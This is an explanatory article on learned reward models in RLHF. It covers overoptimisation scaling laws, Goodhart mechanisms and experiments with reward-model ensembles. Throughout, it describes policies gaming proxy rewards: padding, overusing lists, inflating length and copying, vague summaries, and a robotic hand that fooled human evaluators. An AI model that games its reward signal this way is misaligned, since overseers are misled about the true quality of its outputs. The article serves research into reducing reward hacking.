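# Making learned reward models more reliable: ensembles, hard examples, fresh labels and limits on the policy

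## How reward models are trained, and how optimisation exposes their errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of a language model's answers into a training signal. People cannot grade every answer produced in training, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from a limited sample of human judgements and scores some answers wrongly. With enough training, the policy starts to produce answers that score higher than they should, because training rewards an undeserved high score as much as a deserved one.

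Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or drops. Developers can try to repair the reward model by combining several reward models, giving more weight to comparisons that the model gets wrong, or collecting new labels as the policy changes. The simplest alternative is to leave the reward model unchanged and limit how much the policy may change. The choice between these remedies depends on where the errors come from, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how reward models work.

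### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single ideal answer.

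A label only names a winner, whereas the reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and call the winning and losing responses y_w and y_l. The model assumes that

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

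loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all the pairs. If the network scores the winner two points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores the loser two points higher, the loss is 2.13. The push that a pair exerts on the network equals the probability the network currently gives to the wrong answer, so 0.12 in the one case and 0.88 in the other. The standard loss therefore already leans towards hard pairs, those that the reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, before anyone adds extra weight to them.

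A reward model is normally a pretrained language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to general instructions. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

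The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change it. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. This hardly matters with a single reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the minimum or median of several models' scores is meaningless if those scores have different zero points. They add a small penalty to the loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

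### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights untouched. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. Even so, the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the policy's own, and researchers measure the distance between the two by KL divergence: the average, over the new distribution's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

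KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. If we rank the policy's responses by score and give each a position u between 0 and 1, a single draw is uniformly distributed over u, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for sixty thousand. Beyond small n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

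Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had assumed it was an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. For that model, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers but not for single-word answers.

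The other route changes the policy's weights by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO repeats a simple cycle: sample responses, score them, make the better-than-expected ones more probable and the worse ones less so, and cap the size of each update so that one batch cannot throw the policy off course. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, so that PPO maximises

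r(x, y) − λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning and λ the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

The same team trained policies against one reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Under light optimisation, the summaries improved. When a weaker penalty allowed heavier optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly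 on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### A larger model in place of the human judge

Human labels are too expensive for mapping this rise and fall in detail. Each point on the curve needs many labels because the differences in quality are small, and fitting a scaling law needs many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with a model. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as true quality. The policy produced pairs of responses, and the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. From 100,000 such comparisons, with a tenth held back for testing, they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the output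 with the gold model. Gold scores cost almost nothing, so they could measure the whole curve.

One prompt in their data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the top choice described a tornado as a cloud of swirling air full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top choice was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

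Those averages follow two simple laws. Let d = √KL, and let R be the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly optimisation reverses the gain. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error and did not derive them from theory, which is normally a reason for some doubt. However, they chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

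A worked case shows the shape. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted values, and suppose that the proxy's own score rises as 1.25d. (In the experiments the proxy score was roughly linear in d, though not closely enough for a straight line to predict it well.)

| Samples n | KL (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
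| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. In this example, the peak is 1, at d = 2. By 60,000 samples, the gold score has fallen back to about its value at four samples, while the proxy score has nearly quadrupled over the same range. Someone looking only at the proxy column would miss the gold score's decline.

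For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). As the team acknowledge, the law cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They also found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same rise or fall, so a KL figure from one method is of little use in judging the other. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy score, though PPO reaches a somewhat higher peak.

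β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly logarithmically in parameter count. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Above that, more data helped, but α and β followed no clear law as the data increased.

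Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for that missing law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so a developer should let the budget grow only with the logarithm of the data. Gains also grow slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. Their measurements clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M, which fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, though the larger proxies favour √log M. The theory also assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and they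 leave adaptive label collection to future work.

### Why the curve turns down

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into several mechanisms, two of which are relevant to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the true goal plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, uses the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height does go with skill, but the tallest candidates are less outstanding as players than as tall people. In the simplest model the proxy score is X + Z, with X the gold score and Z independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Given a proxy score of c, the expected gold score is

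c · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises by four fifths as much as the proxy score. This ratio is the same at every level of optimisation, so under this model the gold score keeps rising with more optimisation and never peaks.

Extremal Goodhart can, because optimisation pushes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring them higher well past the length at which they stop being better. They interpret the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α as the regressional loss, and attribute β mostly to the extremal loss. The table above fits this interpretation if the noise variance is a quarter. At 60,000 samples the proxy score is 3.95. The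 regressional loss reduces it to 3.16, and the extremal loss, βd², removes a further 2.50. Gao and colleagues also use this split to argue that repeated rounds of labelling would not change the regressional loss.

This is an interpretation, and no experiment in the paper isolates the two effects. The main alternative explanation is that the noise is not normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, in the same goal-plus-noise model, if the noise follows a power law with thicker tails than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. In that case noise alone makes the curve turn down, without a change of region. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar conclusion for RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With heavy-tailed error, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward but no more true utility than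 the base model. But they also measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This favours the extremal reading for models of this kind, but it may not hold for every future source of reward.

### Four sources of error

Goodhart's categories describe what optimisation does to an error in the reward model. To choose a remedy, it is more useful to ask which of four sources the error came from.

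Chance variation in training comes from the random starting weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But the preference data had not determined the scores of many of the responses that matter, so two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue.

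Shared bias is an error that every model trained on the same data picks up. A well-known example is bias towards longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries, then compared the scores of the original and edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Their smaller reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. Retraining with a new seed changes the random errors but does not remove a shared bias like this.

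Some labels are also wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Not all of the disagreement is error, since some pairs are close enough that either answer is defensible, but the labels don't show the reward model which pairs were close. Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy labelling by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The relationship between data and peak reward kept its form, with a slightly looser fit, which suggests that random mistakes average out given enough comparisons. Mistakes that labellers make in the same direction remain as a shared bias.

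The last source of error is distribution shift, which occurs because the labelled responses come from one policy and the scored responses from another. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved outputs of policies that existed before reinforcement learning. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model scores text unlike its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, on the summarisation task, agreement between reward models about how to rank the policy's outputs fell during training, and fell most where the KL penalty was weak. Held-out accuracy does not measure accuracy on the new outputs, because the held-out pairs also come from the old distribution.

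Chance variation and random label errors fall roughly under regressional Goodhart, and distribution shift under extremal Goodhart, but these sources of error interact. The seed-to-seed differences just described are tiny on familiar responses and large on optimised ones, so distribution shift magnifies chance variation as well as causing failures of its own.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold-model experiment reproduces some of these sources of error better than others. In Gao and colleagues' main design, the labels contain no mistakes because the gold model's ranking is correct by definition. The gold and proxy models are also both networks of the GPT-3 family, and may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer. They add that their policies were too weak to manipulate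 a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for systems that can. The human comparisons from the summarisation work support the basic finding that true quality rises and then falls, but do not confirm the exact curve.

The larger omission is error in human judgement. The gold-model method measures how well a proxy matches its labels, but the labels can also fail to match what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of this second problem. Some are slips by tired or hurried labellers, and others come from what labellers cannot see. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, because the two actions looked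 alike from that angle. In another case, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit. A confident wrong answer can also win a favourable label from someone who does not know the right one. The equivalent in a simulated experiment is an answer that the gold model scores too highly, and the experiment would count that answer as good.

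## Penalising disagreement among five reward models: a test with simulated labels

A reward model's score does not show how reliable it is. Training several models on the same data helps, because the models tend to disagree where the data don't settle what the score should be. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on one dataset with identical settings and used each to score the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. The ten scores varied widely, although the models differed only by chance. A developer can treat that kind of spread as a warning and reduce the policy's reward when only one model gives a high score.

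*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of whether this idea reduces overoptimisation in language models. It used the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues but replaced the single proxy reward model with an ensemble.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose that k models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning these into one reward:

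mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst case = the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised = mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Here λ is the price of disagreement, a separate quantity from the strength of the KL penalty.

The mean cancels some of the members' individual errors, but it isn't a cautious rule, since one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average up. The worst-case rule protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The variance penalty falls between them, and λ has to be chosen. With three members and λ = 0.5, two responses might compare as follows:

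| Response | Member scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| B | 4.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The mean ranks B first because one member gives it a high score. Both cautious rules rank A first, as would any λ above about 0.1. If that member's high score for B is accurate, the cautious rules steer the policy away from the better response.

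### Why the scores need a common zero point

The two cautious rules compare scores across models, which makes sense only if the models share a zero point, and the standard training loss does not ensure that they do.

In the same example, subtracting 5 from both of the first member's scores changes neither its training loss nor its ranking of the two responses. A's scores become −3.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and B's become −0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. The worst-case rule now picks B, because B's minimum is −0.5 and A's is −3.0. The variance-penalised scores, −2.38 for A and 0.25 for B, now favour B too. Only the ranking by mean score is unaffected, because the shift lowers both averages equally. Different zero points may also account for part of the spread in the ten Superman scores.

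The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the loss supplies a common zero point. With it, the loss for a preference pair becomes

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + η(r_w + r_l)²,

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser, and η is a small positive number. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same first term as scores of 1 and −1, but with η = 0.01 the second term is 0.64 for the first pair and zero for the second. Every member that trains on the same pairs therefore ends up with roughly the same zero point, near the average response to the prompt. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, offers this term as an option with a recommended η of 0.01, but leaves it off by default. Someone who trains five models on default settings and takes the minimum may thus be comparing scores on five different scales.

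A method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes the correction after training. It uses data outside each member's share to find the average reward for other responses to the same prompt, and subtracts that average from the member's reward. It then takes the minimum across members.

### The experiment

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models. It wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, picked the better one. Coste and colleagues also made a noisy copy of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

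The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which were trained with the same settings and differed only in the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. Every member was trained on the whole dataset, because training on only part of it would have made the models weaker. The proxies agreed with the labels on 60% to 75% of held-out pairs.

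The team then optimised the policy in two ways, by best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (about 8.4 nats of KL divergence) and by 3,000 steps of PPO. As the baseline, they optimised against each of the five reward models alone and averaged the results.

### Best-of-n: most of the gain comes from averaging

With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the single models when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation up to the largest n. The mean rule also showed none with clean labels, but with noisy labels its gold score eventually began to fall.

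Win rates are easier to interpret than percentages of a reward-model score, which depend on where the scale's zero lies. When the gold model compared answers prompt by prompt, the variance-penalised ensemble beat the single models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. On this measure the benefit was modest, and label noise hardly changed it. The jump from 30% to 75% is probably due largely to single models scoring lower on noisy data, which makes a given gain larger in percentage terms.

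Win rates with noisy labels also help to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of caution:

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalised | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging the five models' scores gives most of the improvement, and penalising disagreement adds one to four points. Under PPO, the penalty adds seven or eight points, and when the ensemble is made of the smallest models, the plain average is barely better than a single model.

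Training one good reward model would take less compute than training five, but the experiment suggests that it would be hard to pick a good one in advance. Of the five single 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest loss on held-out data did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

### PPO: a small KL penalty is still necessary

Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules slowed the fall in gold score under PPO but did not stop it. Combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, they stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the fall, and at that strength the policy lost a significant amount of gold score.

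The difference makes sense because the two penalties apply to different things. A KL penalty penalises all movement away from the starting policy, good or bad. A disagreement penalty applies only where the members' scores diverge, so the policy can still move far in directions that all five models favour. With the disagreement penalty in place, the small KL penalty has much less left to correct.

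The measured disagreement supports this account. When PPO maximised the mean on noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Maximising the mean had moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

The result held up under several changes. With a KL penalty of 0.01 and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best even when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. The advantage also remained when they flipped 35% of the labels instead of 25%, used larger proxies or used more training data. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

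A better reward signal can stop a small policy from padding its answers, but it can't supply facts that the policy never learned. For example, when asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO against a single reward model named the right airport, then said repeatedly, in different words, that it was a major hub. A policy trained against the variance-penalised ensemble gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of downtown.

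The flipped labels were also an easy kind of noise because the flips were random. The experiment did not test systematic annotator mistakes, which all five reward models would learn.

### How strong the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula, which shows what each choice assumes. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight from the optimistic members of the ensemble to the pessimistic ones, at a price of τ for every nat by which the new weights diverge from equal weights. When the adversary has done its worst, the response's score is

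−τ · log[(e^(−r₁/τ) + … + e^(−r_k/τ))/k].

If τ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, and the score is the mean. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring member and the score becomes the minimum. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2τ), which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

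In the example above, λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1. For response B, the adversary cuts the first member's weight from a third to about 1.5%, giving a score of 1.39. The variance-penalised rule gave 0.81, lower than any of the three members' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members can produce a score that low. The rule does so because the variance counts a member far above the rest as heavily as one far below, and B's scores are far from normally distributed. For response A, whose scores lie close together, the two formulas agree to two decimal places.

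Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave one less number to tune. But with a KL penalty of 0.01, this gives λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for best-of-n in the 2023 experiment. The derivation allows τ and the penalty strength to differ by some factor, and they note that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for an ensemble whose variance does not match its real uncertainty. Their argument is theoretical, and λ still has to be chosen by experiment.

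Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), or 71% for five members and 100% for three. This especially affects best-of-n sampling, because among thousands of responses, some will have five scores that are close together by chance and so avoid the penalty.

More members would help, but slowly, and they would not remove a bias that all members share. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the members' average tends towards the true reward, the gap between the resulting policy and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. At that rate, five members cut the gap by 55% compared with one, but going from four to five cuts it by only about a tenth. This agrees with the small benefit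 that Coste and colleagues saw from a fifth member.

### What an ensemble costs

Five reward models take five times the fine-tuning and five times the scoring of one. They need no extra pretraining, since each starts from a copy of the same pretrained model. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble therefore takes less compute than a single larger reward model that a developer would first have to pretrain. Scoring may also be a small part of the total compute. In their best-of-n runs, writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

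In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that a reinforcement learning step for a 1-billion-parameter policy took 7.48 seconds with a three-member ensemble and 7.54 seconds with a single reward model. However, the ensemble's members were less than half the size of the single model, and full-sized members would have taken up more memory. Ensembles whose members share most of one network need even less computation and memory.

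The other drawback of a cautious rule is that it rejects some good responses. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, found that taking the minimum performed worse overall than the alternatives, while the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on summarisation. These results may differ from those of the 2023 experiment partly because the two teams optimised to different degrees. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 samples per prompt in best-of-n, or 3.2 nats, and at that level there may be few gross overestimates for a cautious rule to correct.

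### Later tests of the idea

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the finding that plain averaging is weak, but their results for the penalty are less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for solving grade-school mathematics problems was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, with no deduction for disagreement. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept rising.

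Banerjee and colleagues instead leave the average reward unchanged and multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores, so the policy is penalised more for moving towards a disputed response than towards an agreed one. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary optimisation left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-weighted version. They then trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward source, where one of the reward sources was an ensemble of ten reward models. True rewards varied less from run to run with the weighted method, but ordinary optimisation can reach a higher reward when the estimates happen to be accurate.

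*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds and robot simulations. The method discounts rewards where the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or where simulated annotators disagree. These environments are far simpler than free text, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a language model.

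The least favourable evidence comes from Ono and colleagues, who used a penalised ensemble as a baseline for a method of their own. It had three members and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Penalised ensemble |
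|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On summarisation, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model with every policy, and it left the smallest policy worse than before training. On general instructions, the task closest to the 2023 experiment, training against a single model lowered the win rate. The ensemble prevented most or all of that drop, but the policy still finished with about the same win rate as before training.

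The ensemble was a baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method, and such baselines often get less attention than the method itself. Four of the six ensemble figures come from a single run, and the ensemble had only three members, fewer than the four or five that worked best in 2023. But Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its gold win rate, and when they replaced the small members with full-sized ones for the Pythia 1B policy, the win rate was still only 5.9%. A second judge, from a different model family, also ranked the ensemble below the single reward model for that policy. A penalty on disagreement can protect a policy only from errors on which the members disagree, and three models trained on the same labels may share the important errors.

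## Ensembles whose members make the same mistakes

In the simulated test by Coste and colleagues, the reward models' scores differed enough for an ensemble and a small KL penalty to stop overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test with human preference data. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, but the policies still learned several ways to earn undeserved reward because the reward models in each ensemble shared weaknesses.

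### Equal accuracy, different scores

The team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of the text corpus each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a dialogue assistant. In the third, the reward model estimated whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

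The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but scored new responses differently. This is called underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and pass the usual accuracy test, and the data doesn't determine which one a training run produces.

Best-of-n sampling exposed the differences. The team used one 3-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had the other models score its choice:

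| Model scoring the choice | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with a different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

When one reward model selected the summaries, the gain in score was 89% as large under other models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large under models from other runs. The rest of the gain came from features that only the selecting model or others from its pretraining run rewarded. Larger models did not solve the problem, since the figure for other runs was 80% at 220 million parameters. Two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed, and in 26% if they did not.

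### Pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds

These figures suggest that reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar to check one another well. To test this, the team built ensembles of five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and others that differed in the pretraining seed. The judge was a larger T5 model, which they had fine-tuned on the same preference data and which agreed with 79.5% of held-out human labels on summaries. The table shows how often the judge preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy, when the ensembles used the mean score:

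| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

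The summaries were the best of 64 samples, and the dialogue replies were the best of 32. For the largest summarisation models, varying the fine-tuning seed cut the share of lost comparisons from 14.7% to 12.7%, while varying the pretraining seed cut it to 10.0%.

The extra diversity requires five pretraining runs, however, and a developer could use that compute to train one larger model instead. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, but on summaries they did no better than one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%). On dialogue they did slightly better (79.2% against 77.9%).

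Pretraining diversity mattered most under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further than best-of-64 does. These are the judge's scores for dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models:

| Strength of KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

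The choice of reward model hardly mattered when the penalty was strong. When it was weak, scores collapsed with both the single model and the ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning seed. The ensemble whose members differed in pretraining seed did much better, though its score also fell once the penalty dropped below 0.05. With 3-billion-parameter members, both kinds of ensemble were still improving at 0.01, the weakest penalty tested.

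Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that a shared pretrained model was a problem. They made several copies of one model, gave each a new output layer and trained each on a random half of the comparisons. They measured each prediction's error against a model trained on the full set of human labels. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was never above 0.36, so disagreement was only a weak sign of error. Giving the members different halves of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, which is close to what the Google team later tried.

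### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five behaviors that the policies had learned during reinforcement learning and that were far from anything in the preference data. The ensemble in this test averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds, and it prevented none of these behaviors.

In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After the team trained a policy against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The share rose about as much when the team trained policies against three of the five members separately, so averaging the members' scores could not remove the bias toward lists.

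Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length during training, and so did the longest passage that each summary copied from its post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training increased both length and copying far beyond the range of the data.

Training for factual consistency instead quickly made news summaries shorter, and fewer of them included numbers. A short, vague summary contains little that could be wrong, and every reward model scored such summaries highly. On this task, ensembles were only slightly better than single models, and it made little difference which seeds varied.

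An answer with a list had been no more likely to win a comparison than to lose one, so the labels were no reason to use so many lists. Still, these changes may not have made the answers worse, since a list can be better than the paragraph it replaces and no people rated the final policies.

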